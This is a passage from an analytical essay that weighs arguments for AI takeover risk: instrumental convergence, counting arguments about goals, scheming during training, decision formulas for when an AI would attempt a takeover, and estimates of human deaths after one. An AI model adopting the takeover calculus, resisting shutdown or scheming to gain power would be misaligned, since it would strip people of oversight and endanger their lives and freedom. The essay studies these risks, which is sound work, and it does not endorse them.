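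The third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. In a game with ten prizes, for example, the AI can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. There are ten plans, one for each prize, and nine of them begin with waiting. If the AI's desires are random, it has a 90 per cent chance of waiting on the first day.

Gallow didn't find a general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources. Making itself more intelligent could leave more to chance, since the AI can't be sure what its more intelligent successor would decide. A bias towards having more choices later can also work against survival. Suppose the AI can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an AI with random desires is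 much more likely to play than to take the safe option. The example is artificial, because it gives the AI no choices after it takes the safe option.

### Single choices and long plans

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow's paper deals mostly with single choices, whereas the dangerous cases would involve a series of them, with an AI gathering resources now to use later. They add that the short part of the paper on series of choices doesn't fundamentally contradict the instrumental convergence thesis.

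The reply is strong. Gallow extends the fifty-fifty result to agents that choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it, and says that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two plans. This is true in the game with ten prizes, where the AI's desires are as likely to favour the plan to take the first prize as the plan to take the seventh. Yet the AI still waits on the first day nine times out of ten, because most of the plans begin with waiting. People who worry about AI want to know whether its plan will include gaining resources, and that depends on what share of the best plans include that step, even if any two complete plans are evenly matched.

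But the reply doesn't show that the share is large. An attempt to gain power may be favoured because it opens up many plans, but people's resistance counts against it by making the result of each plan less certain. Gallow's theorems don't establish which effect is stronger in a realistic case. Gallow also warns that "more likely" can still mean unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

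Some people argue that a superintelligence could gain power so easily that the drawbacks of pursuing it would hardly matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a version of this argument about disempowering humanity. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. The objection seems only partly right. An AI might hate interrupting its calculations, and greater intelligence wouldn't change that. But the time an attempt takes and the chance that it fails are drawbacks for almost any goal, and greater ability reduces both.

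*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis for reasons like these, and says that critiques such as Gallow's don't dissolve the safety concern but "change the empirical burden". One empirical question is how much an AI that already has plenty of power would gain from more. If the values it places on different outcomes are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best of nine outcomes is worth 0.9 on average and the best of 99 is worth 0.99. An AI with those two values would choose the larger set if doing so carried no risk, but wouldn't accept more than about a 9 per cent risk of ending up with nothing to get it. An AI could rationally risk far more if it valued a few outcomes vastly more than the rest, as one that wants as much of something as possible might.

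## Can unknown goals be treated as random draws?

The theorems about doors, rooms and lotteries assume an agent with randomly assigned values. Developers don't assign an AI's values at random, but some well-known arguments for danger treat those values as though they were random draws. In a typical version of the argument, an advanced AI could have any of a vast range of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival, so the AI will almost certainly have goals outside that fraction unless something steers it toward them. This is a counting argument, because it bases the likelihood of a result on the number of ways that result could come about.

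Yudkowsky has stressed the size of the space of possible minds since 2008. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by the pseudonymous blogger Gyges, quotes a Yudkowsky essay about the roughly two to the trillionth power minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. Like the orthogonality thesis, this point concerns which minds are possible, and it doesn't help predict which one a particular training run will produce.

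Gyges thinks the book confuses these two questions, and that "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned" makes sense only if one imagines drawing a mind at random. This is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky and Soares also give an argument that doesn't require a random draw. In the book's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, they describe a chatbot's friendliness as the current balancing point of many inner drives, which will shift when the AI becomes smarter or controls more of what it sees. But the new balance might also leave people alive and free. To say that it almost certainly won't, they need a view about how likely each possible new balance is.

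### Why a count is not enough

Mathematicians call such a view a probability measure. It gives every region of the space a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. For a finite list of goals, the odds that an AI's goal is favourable to people are

(number of favourable goals ÷ number of other goals) × (average probability of a favourable goal ÷ average probability of another goal).

Counting goals gives the fraction that are favourable, but the probability of getting one also depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. Suppose there is one favourable goal for every million others. If all goals are equally likely, the odds are a million to one against getting a favourable one. If training makes a favourable goal a million times as likely as a typical other goal, the odds are even. If training makes it a billion times as likely, the odds are a thousand to one in favour.

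With infinitely many goals, the first fraction has no value until somebody decides how to weight the goals. For every whole number n, an AI could want to calculate n digits of pi, or want people to stay free for n years. Both lists are infinite, so counting their entries doesn't show which kind of goal is more common.

A lottery player can ignore the second fraction because the organisers have made every ticket equally likely to win. Ignoring it for AI goals requires the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "favourable" and "not favourable", a favourable goal has a 50 per cent chance. MIRI is right to call that a fallacy, but giving every goal an equal chance applies the same principle to a longer list of possibilities.

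The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous example of this problem in 1889. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone randomly draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick both ends of the chord at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end. The chord is longer than a side if its other end falls between the two remaining corners, which is a third of the way round. The answer is 1/3.
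- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The answer is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if the point lies inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

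Each method treats its own starting point as uniformly random, and the question gives no reason to prefer one method over another. The problem has a definite answer once somebody says how they will produce the chord. Spinning a pointer twice to choose the chord's ends gives 1/3, and throwing long straws from a distance at a small circle on the floor gives about 1/2.

One can likewise count goals by the sentences that describe them, by the ways of ranking outcomes, or by the settings of a network's weights that would produce them. The share of goals that are favourable can differ greatly depending on which count is used. Training produces the goals, so the right probability for each goal depends on what training does.

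### Similar outcomes and shuffled values

The shutdown example has the same weakness. If the nine outcomes the AI can reach by staying on are all alike to it, its chance of avoiding shutdown falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent. If the nine fall into three groups of near-copies, there are effectively three outcomes against one, and the chance is 75 per cent.

Real agents usually value similar worlds similarly, so Gallow's assumption that an AI's values for different worlds are independent is a poor one. Which worlds count as similar also depends on the AI's goal. An AI that wants digits of pi would care little whether humanity was free or enslaved if both worlds contained the same number of digits, while an AI that wants people to be free would care mostly about that difference. So a forecaster can't count the distinct outcomes without knowing something about the AI's goal.

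The Dreamland example, with its large network of sheep-counting states, relies on this weakness. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the reply that a sophisticated agent would value those states equally, but notes that accepting this reply means giving up the counting that the theorem depends on.

Thorstad also objects more generally to the way Turner and colleagues reassign an agent's values among the states. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and seven other states at 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1. It prefers shutdown, but if someone shuffled the eight numbers at random, the 3 would land on shutdown only one time in eight. Thorstad points out that the agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled ones. The shuffled values help predict its behaviour only if the agent could easily have ended up with them.

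Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Swapping the numbers would make Thorstad a robber. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the ways to shuffle the four values make a crime the best option. But listing more crimes doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to have become a criminal, because upbringing isn't a random shuffle of values.

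This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast about trained AIs, but it doesn't show that the values an AI could easily have had are safe. The agent in the coin game, for example, learned to go right instead of getting the coin. A forecaster needs to know which goals are near misses of this kind, and they are probably a small and uneven selection from all possible goals. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence with even imperfect moral learning would conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, but it could reach that conclusion without being motivated by it.

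### The argument that proves too much

AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, is the best-known attack on counting arguments. It criticises an argument about scheming, which means performing well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent if people use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme. An AI that performs well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, whereas almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so one might expect training to produce a schemer.

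Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Suppose the network trains on 992 of the pairs. A function that gets all 992 right can still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other problems, so the number of such functions has about 430 million digits. Almost all of them get nearly every new problem wrong. By this reasoning, the trained network should be useless on new problems, but in the experiment it learned to solve many of them.

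Some networks fit their training data but do poorly on new data, and training could have found them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks like this. They got almost every training example right but scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent.

Before deep learning, many researchers expected large networks to overfit, meaning to fit their training examples and fail on new ones. By 2024 they had known for years that this was wrong and were asking why. Part of the answer is that many settings of the weights produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have far more settings than complicated ones. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise well mainly because, among the settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take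 up most of the volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured the region around a network's weights in which its behaviour stays much the same. Networks that overfit had smaller regions, as the hypothesis predicts.

Other experiments gave results that seemed to conflict. When researchers guessed weights at random until a network fit up to 32 training examples, it did worse on new data than a normally trained one. Using a different method and larger datasets, researchers found that a typical network that fit the data often did as well as a trained one or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied small image-recognition networks in which every weight was either +1 or −1, and estimated how many of the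 possible settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. With training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, the advantage of normal training over a random draw generally shrank as the data grew.

So a random draw can be a fair model of training if it is made from the weight settings that fit the data. Such a draw can give quite good predictions, at least for small networks that classify images, whereas drawing from all the functions that fit the data gives absurd ones.

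### Counting programs instead of functions

Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made much the same distinction in reply to Belrose and Pope. He agrees that counting functions is a mistake, but says that sound counting arguments count programs or weight settings. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. The line is a single function, while endlessly many other functions match the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But there are also endlessly many programs that compute the line, because one can take a short program and pad it with junk.

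Suppose, for illustration, that all programs are 2,000 bits long, that describing the line takes 50 bits, and that memorising the points takes 1,000. Describing the line leaves 1,950 bits free and memorising leaves 1,000, so 2⁹⁵⁰ times as many programs describe the line as memorise the points. If we count correctly, we should therefore expect the network to generalise.

A preference for simplicity might still predict bad goals. In the discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that a program that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, so counting and simplicity both favour an arbitrary goal. Byrnes assumes that training can't rule such goals out, because a sufficiently clever AI with any long-term goal would see that giving good answers would help it achieve that goal.

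If Byrnes is right about that, the success of networks at addition is less reassuring. Researchers can catch an overfitted network by giving it new problems, and then try another method, but a schemer would solve the new problems too. One participant in the discussion cited the coin game, where a little more variety in training largely fixed the problem. Byrnes replied that those agents were nowhere near capable of scheming. The coin result is therefore good evidence about simple systems, and about capable ones that haven't yet learned to scheme, but it can't show that more varied training would remove a goal that an AI had reason to hide.

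Byrnes concedes that deception takes extra computation, which is some evidence against it. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can escape. Both points concern what training favours, so they bear on the second fraction in the formula, where the real disagreement lies. Hubinger admits that nobody understands the weights of real networks well enough to do the count that the corrected argument requires effectively.

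### What was it reasonable to expect?

Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, which he calls the "hazy" counting argument. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope answer that there also seemed to be lots of ways for a model to overfit.

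In reply, Carlsmith imagines that Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, it is reasonable to think Bob probably ate Chinese food. Now suppose that on an earlier outing Bob could have chosen any of a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses or one escape room, and he played golf. Counting the options would have wrongly predicted a cinema, but it is still the best guide to where Bob ate. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks someone who knew nothing about how networks behave would have been right to give overfitting a substantial probability, even though networks turned out not to overfit.

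That seems right, so "no evidence" in the essay's title is too strong. People need some reasoning of this kind. If one of a town's thousand inhabitants is a murderer and there are no clues, nobody should be 50 per cent confident that it is a particular neighbour. But the restaurant example also shows how weak such evidence is, since a friend's remark that Bob hates Chinese food would outweigh the evidence from all thousand restaurants.

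The fact that networks don't overfit could be evidence against scheming if it revealed a bias in training that also works against schemers. Carlsmith asks what that bias is. If training favours simplicity, it might also favour schemers, because they can have simple goals, although Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires outweighs this advantage. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify a figure that low. They would also need strong evidence that training works against schemers, which their essay only sketches briefly.

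### Is there a goal to draw?

Belrose and Pope have a separate objection to counting goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed saving the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If an AI stored its goal in one place and had general machinery for achieving whatever was stored there, the goal would explain the AI's behaviour. One could then spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and the comparison with addition would fail.

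They doubt that training produces such a design. Machinery that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its current goal, so a network trained for particular tasks does better by specialising. They think a trained AI has many habits that different situations trigger, and that its "goal" is just a convenient summary of its behaviour.

Even an explicit internal objective might not work as a goal. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the hospital asks for far more plans, they expect the system to find ones that exploit flaws in the scoring program, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating, rather than a plot to blackmail the administration. Such a plan would be useless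 to patients, but it wouldn't be an attempt to gain power.

The example gives some reason to doubt that every internal score becomes a long-term goal. It is less convincing for an AI that can reason about its aims, as a mature AI can by definition. Carlsmith observes that people book a flight to New York because they want to go there and know that the flight will take them. An AI trained on long projects might well learn to plan this way, however its goals first arose.

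Treating goals as summaries of behaviour doesn't make them easy to predict either. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. The difference between flies and dots matters little in an ordinary pond, but it matters a great deal in a pond full of floating black beads. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which of an AI's behavioural patterns will matter most in situations unlike its training. Their view replaces the question of which goal an AI has with the question of how it will behave in new situations, and answering that also requires knowledge of its training.

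### Would almost any weighting give the same answer?

Defenders of counting arguments can accept all this and say that the exact measure doesn't matter. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter argued that most goals differ from human values under every reasonable measure anyone has defined. Nothing in a list of programs or weight settings singles out human happiness, so a measure that gave it a large share would have to contain a lot of specific information about people.

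This is plausible for measures that people choose without looking at training. But a training process can contain that kind of information. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, probably only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, since there are so many other ways to arrange a body around a brain. Yet clever land animals usually have legs, because legs were useful and natural selection kept them. Someone who knew only about the possible sequences would have thought legs were an amazing coincidence.

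Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist claim that evolution could never have found a working protein, because only one sequence in 10⁷⁷ or so works. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing sequences at random. For example, the human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 per cent alike. AI developers likewise start from human writing and earlier models, so Gyges expects their next model to resemble the last one.

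The comparison with legs is fair, but natural selection tested whether legs worked, and developers may be unable to test whether an AI's motives are friendly. An animal with legs that only looked functional would fail to walk, whereas an AI that only looked friendly could score as well as one that was. Selection can make friendly behaviour common even if it is rare among possible behaviours, but it can make friendly motives common only if they are easier to learn than other motives, or if other motives sometimes lead to visibly unfriendly behaviour.

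### What information about training changes

One way to quantify the dispute is to ask how much information it takes to pick out a favourable goal. Each perfectly informative bit halves the remaining possibilities, so if one in a million possible goals is favourable, picking it out takes about 20 bits. If the share is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits, it takes 1,000 bits, about as much as a computer uses to store 125 characters of plain text. An extremely small share is therefore not much of an obstacle by itself. Developers train models on trillions of words, and only a minute part of that information would need to push the AI's motives in the right direction.

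Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the amount needed is in fact impractically large. They consider an AI that maximises a fixed objective r̂, a scoring rule that judges outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. The designers' true preferences are r*. If the designers convey those preferences in a message of k bits, then

k ≥ I(r*; r̂),

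where I, the mutual information, measures how much the objective reveals about the true preferences. Under the conditions they set out, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe once the AI is capable enough, unless I is prohibitively large.

They also explain why a random goal is more dangerous than random behaviour. A robot with an untrained network will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen score for what its cameras see would rearrange the world to raise that score, and the result might be nothing like the world people need. In this model, the danger comes from competence, and limiting the AI's abilities by the right amount makes it both safe and useful.

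Marklund and colleagues improve on an ordinary counting argument by making their probabilities explicit and letting designers supply information. But they consider settings where nearly all outcomes are worth close to nothing to people, and where the AI maximises its objective without direct limits on its actions. They say their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce. Even so, a trained AI may not adopt such an objective as its own goal. It might act on a set of habits, or refuse certain actions whatever the outcome.

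When people know almost nothing about how an AI was trained, counting possible goals gives them good reason not to assume that it will be friendly, and some reason to give unfriendly goals a substantial probability. The count can't justify calling a friendly AI "vanishingly unlikely", because a modest amount of relevant information could change the odds by a factor larger than the count itself. Evidence about training can also raise the odds of unfriendly goals, for example if developers keep rewarding models for results that are easiest to get by deceiving people.

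Behaviour in training rules out most possible goals, since an AI that wanted only to output the letter Q, for example, would score badly unless it was clever enough to hide that. The remaining candidates include wanting to help, wanting approval, wanting a high score, and hiding some other ambition. An AI in the last group could have almost any goal, so the number of possible goals still matters there. But whether an AI ends up in that group depends on whether it learns to scheme before training has given it other motives, and we can't work that out by counting possible goals.

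## When would indifferent goals cost people their lives or freedom?

Suppose training leaves an AI with goals that give people no weight. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is enough for disaster if the AI is powerful and at least one of its goals is open-ended, meaning that more resources would always let it achieve more of what it wants. People use land and energy that the AI could take, and they could also build another superintelligence, which might force the first to share the universe's resources or might even destroy it. *Instrumental Convergence* calls preventing this an urgent goal for the AI, because people decide how soon a rival appears. Yudkowsky and Soares think a group of AIs that had agreed to share resources would have the same goal, since every newcomer would leave less for the existing members.

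These two reasons to interfere with people could lead to very different treatment. An AI that worried only about rivals would mainly threaten people's freedom. It might stop them from building advanced AI and otherwise leave them alone. Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that governments already keep some dangerous technologies out of private hands without ruining anyone's daily life. An AI that wanted every available resource would also threaten people's lives, because it would eventually want the resources that keep them alive.

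### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad breaks the argument into three claims of increasing strength:

- Power would make many different goals easier to achieve.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but people often argue for the first and assume that the rest follows. Thorstad uses money to show why it doesn't. More money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, and Thorstad hopes for a monthly salary, but wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Very few people try to rule the world, partly because they would fail and partly because most people don't want to.

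This is a good reason not to infer that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them. But Thorstad leaves the bank alone largely out of concern for other people, which an indifferent AI by definition lacks. Such an AI would hold back only for reasons that might stop a burglar with no conscience, such as the risk, the effort and having better things to do. The example therefore shows that the danger depends heavily on the AI being completely indifferent, but it doesn't show that such an AI would be safe.

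Thorstad doubts that misalignment alone would be catastrophic. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad thinks a catastrophe would require a much stronger form of misalignment. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI sees far too little wrong with disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", the AI may see plenty wrong with disempowering people, but it wants something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm.

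The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of how such a failure might happen. A superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone on Earth tumours to speed up medical trials. When Thorstad described this plan to GPT-4o, it rejected the plan because the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad concludes that AIs able to understand language and morality are unlikely to take a badly worded order so literally. That seems right, but GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what an AI would want, because Zhou and Ackerman found that models did no better work when offered prizes they had said they valued.

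Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the stronger claims. They argue that a sufficiently superior AI would gain a great deal from disempowering humanity and lose little by it. They also suggest that many humans would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely.

Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges the claim about benefits. An action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, and Sharadin argues that for most goals, seizing an extreme amount of resources is no better than acquiring a moderate amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme amounts would be better for many open-ended goals. They also consider the objection that an AI might have more direct ways to get what it wants than seeking power, and answer that an AI that can do many things at once could also seek power. Similarly, drinking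 water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they also look after their health in other ways.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue, without relying on instrumental convergence, that nobody would feel comfortable if superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth and every theory about their intentions had failed. This supports caution, but it doesn't show that most misaligned AIs would go as far as Thorstad's third claim requires. They say only that the takeover argument is credible, and that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

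They also concede that AIs that run on habits, or whose goals have clear limits, may be less drawn to extremes. This is especially important because they think alignment itself could let a small group of people use a very powerful, obedient AI to subjugate everyone else. Limiting an AI's goals is one of the few approaches they mention that might make an AI takeover less likely without making the AI easier to misuse.

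### One cheesecake or as many as possible

Yudkowsky and Soares imagined an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Suppose one such AI wants a single giant cheesecake and another wants as many as it can get. Their goals are equally strange, indifferent to people and hard to foresee, but the two AIs would probably behave very differently.

As in Tarsney's gamble on near-absolute power, an AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success, p, is greater than u, the value of carrying on peacefully on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 1. It may also dislike some of what it would have to do along the way. If that dislike costs it c on the same scale, whether or not it succeeds, it should make the attempt only if

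p > u + c.

Here are some illustrative figures for AIs with no such dislike, so that c is 0:

| What the AI wants | Value of carrying on peacefully (u) | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One cheesecake, which it has a 99% chance of getting peacefully | 0.99 | Over 99% |
| As many as possible, each worth the same; it can get 10 peacefully or 10 billion by taking over | 0.000000001 | Over one in a billion |
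| As many as possible, but the first 10 give it half of all the value it could ever get | 0.5 | Over 50% |

The first AI is satiable, since a limited amount of resources can give it everything it wants. It still isn't perfectly safe, because it would gain the missing 1 per cent from a takeover that was certain to succeed. It might also want to guard its cheesecake forever, or keep checking the height. To be safe in a world where takeovers are easy, it would have to be satisfied with very probably getting what it wants. The third AI has an open-ended goal, yet it would need far better odds than the second to attempt a takeover, so the danger also depends on how quickly an AI's interest in having more falls off.

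Yudkowsky and Soares expect mature AIs to be insatiable because they will have so many preferences. In a passage from the book, quoted by Carlsmith, they write that in a huge mix of preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", which makes the whole mix impossible to satisfy fully. If each preference independently had a 1 per cent chance of being open-ended, a mix of 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a mix of 1,000 would almost certainly contain one.

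Carlsmith objects that the book doesn't establish that AIs will have so many preferences. More importantly, wanting more doesn't determine what an AI will do overall, because it may be fairly content already, afraid of failing, or averse to the steps involved. Suppose an AI can get 99 per cent of everything it could ever value peacefully, and the last 1 per cent comes from an open-ended preference. Like the AI that wants one cheesecake, it would need a better than 99 per cent chance of success to make a takeover worth the risk. But if the value of the open-ended part keeps growing in proportion to resources, it will eventually far outweigh the rest, however small it was at first. The book's argument works much better for preferences that grow in this way, but it doesn't show that training will produce them.

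Goals also differ in scope and time span. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system that wants to make as much money as possible, by any means and at any time, with one that wants to give good advice on a single trade within the next minute. The second system would gain little from controlling civilisation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think companies have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals. Carlsmith agrees that companies will want AIs that work towards results over several years, but sees no clear commercial reason to make them care about all future galaxies. An AI might also pursue a long-term result only because someone told it to, and stop when told to stop.

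Impatience makes a takeover less attractive too. If each year of waiting halves the value an AI places on a gain, and a takeover would take two years, the AI should value anything it gains afterwards at most a quarter as much as the same gain today.

The term c stands for an AI's rules about its own conduct, which Carlsmith distinguishes from goals about outcomes. An AI with a rule against lying won't lie now, even if its honesty will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. An AI that aimed to minimise its lifetime total of lies would lie now to avoid the five, and it might even seek power so that nobody could ever force it to lie again. A rule about its own conduct gives an AI no such reason to control the future.

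The more ways an AI has to take over, the more likely it is to find one that its rules don't exclude. Suppose there are ten ways, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of breaking some rule the AI cares about. The chance that its rules exclude all ten is only 35 per cent, and with a hundred ways it is about 0.003 per cent. These figures overstate the risk if the AI has one general rule against taking control from people, because that rule could exclude every way. But somebody would have to get that rule right, including what counts as taking control. Carlsmith also wants people to limit what AIs can do, which would leave fewer ways for the rules to exclude.

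An AI's chance of successfully taking over matters in two ways. It determines whether an attempt is worth the risk, and an AI that could take over easily usually has more ways to do it. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI would rationally attempt a takeover only if it saw some realistic chance of success. Bales notes that if a group of AIs could seize control very easily, even those with modest goals might agree to do it and share the benefits.

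The value of carrying on peacefully depends partly on how people treat AIs. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, point out that AIs might live in quite hostile conditions. If people kept destroying them, replacing them with better models and frustrating most of their goals, a catastrophic bid for power would become more likely. Such treatment lowers u in the formula, so an AI with the same goals would bid for power at lower odds of success.

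### When sparing people costs almost nothing

Even after a takeover, an AI that cared about people a little might let them live. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers this possibility in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that if misaligned AIs had all the power and no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Through such a delay, an AI that hopes to use the resources of many galaxies would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually have, so a very weak wish to keep people alive could be enough.

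Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a weak reason of this kind at perhaps 85 per cent. They might care slightly themselves, or some other powerful party, such as aliens they met later, might pay them to spare people. Greenblatt also sees about a 20 per cent chance that a weak reason wouldn't be enough:

- The AI might be impatient. The one that halves the value of things for every year of waiting would lose almost 6 per cent of its future by waiting a month.
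- Several AIs might be racing to expand, so that any one of them that stopped to protect people would fall behind.
- The AI might simply never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work.

Together these figures give a chance of about 70 per cent that a weak reason exists and is enough, which Greenblatt then raises slightly because some AIs might care a good deal more or might not want to expand quickly. Greenblatt considers two other ways people might die and arrives at these estimates, all of which assume that a takeover has happened:

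| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | No single figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at around 25 per cent. A commenter on an earlier forum post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 than 99 per cent. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the reasoning is more useful than the exact figures.

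The result depends heavily on that 85 per cent. One reader of the notes accepted the general argument but gave no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little. Using the midpoint, 12.5 per cent, lowers the chance that a weak reason both exists and is enough from about 70 per cent to about 10. The reader argued that instilling real care for people would take great success at alignment, and that developers who had achieved it would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but a failed attempt at alignment might still produce a reluctance to kill, since that is much less than developers are aiming for.

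The reader also described what such an AI might value. Suppose it loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 for each star it uses for its own purposes, and gains 10 for each star it gives to people. With eight billion people alive, it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them all, but it would never give them a star to use as they liked. If sparing them meant giving up more than that, its other aims would outweigh their lives, which is what Thorstad calls rapid swamping.

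Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that giving an AI some good values isn't the same as giving it all of them with a low weight. An AI that cared about everything people care about, but only a billionth as much as it cared about its other aims, might give people a billionth of the universe to use well, which would still be a vast amount. But if it lacked some of those values, it might use that billionth for something nobody would want.

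Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another, so it might alter humanity before preserving it. Similarly, people who love nature might want to rid it of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony. An AI might also fulfil people's wishes for spite and vengeance along with their better ones, or hold them to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these only as illustrations, since they think the AI most likely wouldn't care about people at all.

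This worry rests on value fragility, the idea that pursuing slightly wrong values to an extreme tends to produce a world that is almost worthless by human standards. Carlsmith accepts this for the sake of argument for AIs that care directly about the long-term future and pursue their aims extremely hard. But fragility mostly concerns what an AI does after it has taken over. Carlsmith points out that if takeover were easy enough, the usual argument would predict that even an AI with perfect values would take over. Fragility makes a takeover more likely only if the AI, in turn, regards a future run by people as almost worthless, which would push u towards zero.

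The two sides disagree less about slight caring than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would rarely give people a good future, while Greenblatt argues that it would often keep them alive, and people survive in several of the book's examples. Greenblatt's definition of death also includes an AI changing people into something very different without their informed consent, so the estimates already cover the AI that edits humanity. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to want this, because if it reflected on its values it would probably end up caring about something less specific than the people who happened to be alive. The two sides now mainly disagree about how often training would leave an AI with even a slight concern for people, which nobody has measured.

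### Alive but not in charge

Greenblatt doesn't think people who survived a takeover would be free. An AI with only a faint wish to keep them alive might put them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Or it might scan their brains and run the scans on a computer, which could use as little as a trillionth of its resources. Even if it left the Earth intact, people would have lost the rest of the universe and any say in what happened to it.

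Bales distinguishes three ways in which people can lose power. Domination means that someone has illegitimate power over them. A good basketball coach also has power over the players, deciding how they train and who plays where, but the players consent and the coach is trying to help them. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. These can come apart, as a few imagined outcomes show:

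| Outcome | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI runs a comfortable world and ignores people's objections | Yes | Little | Yes |
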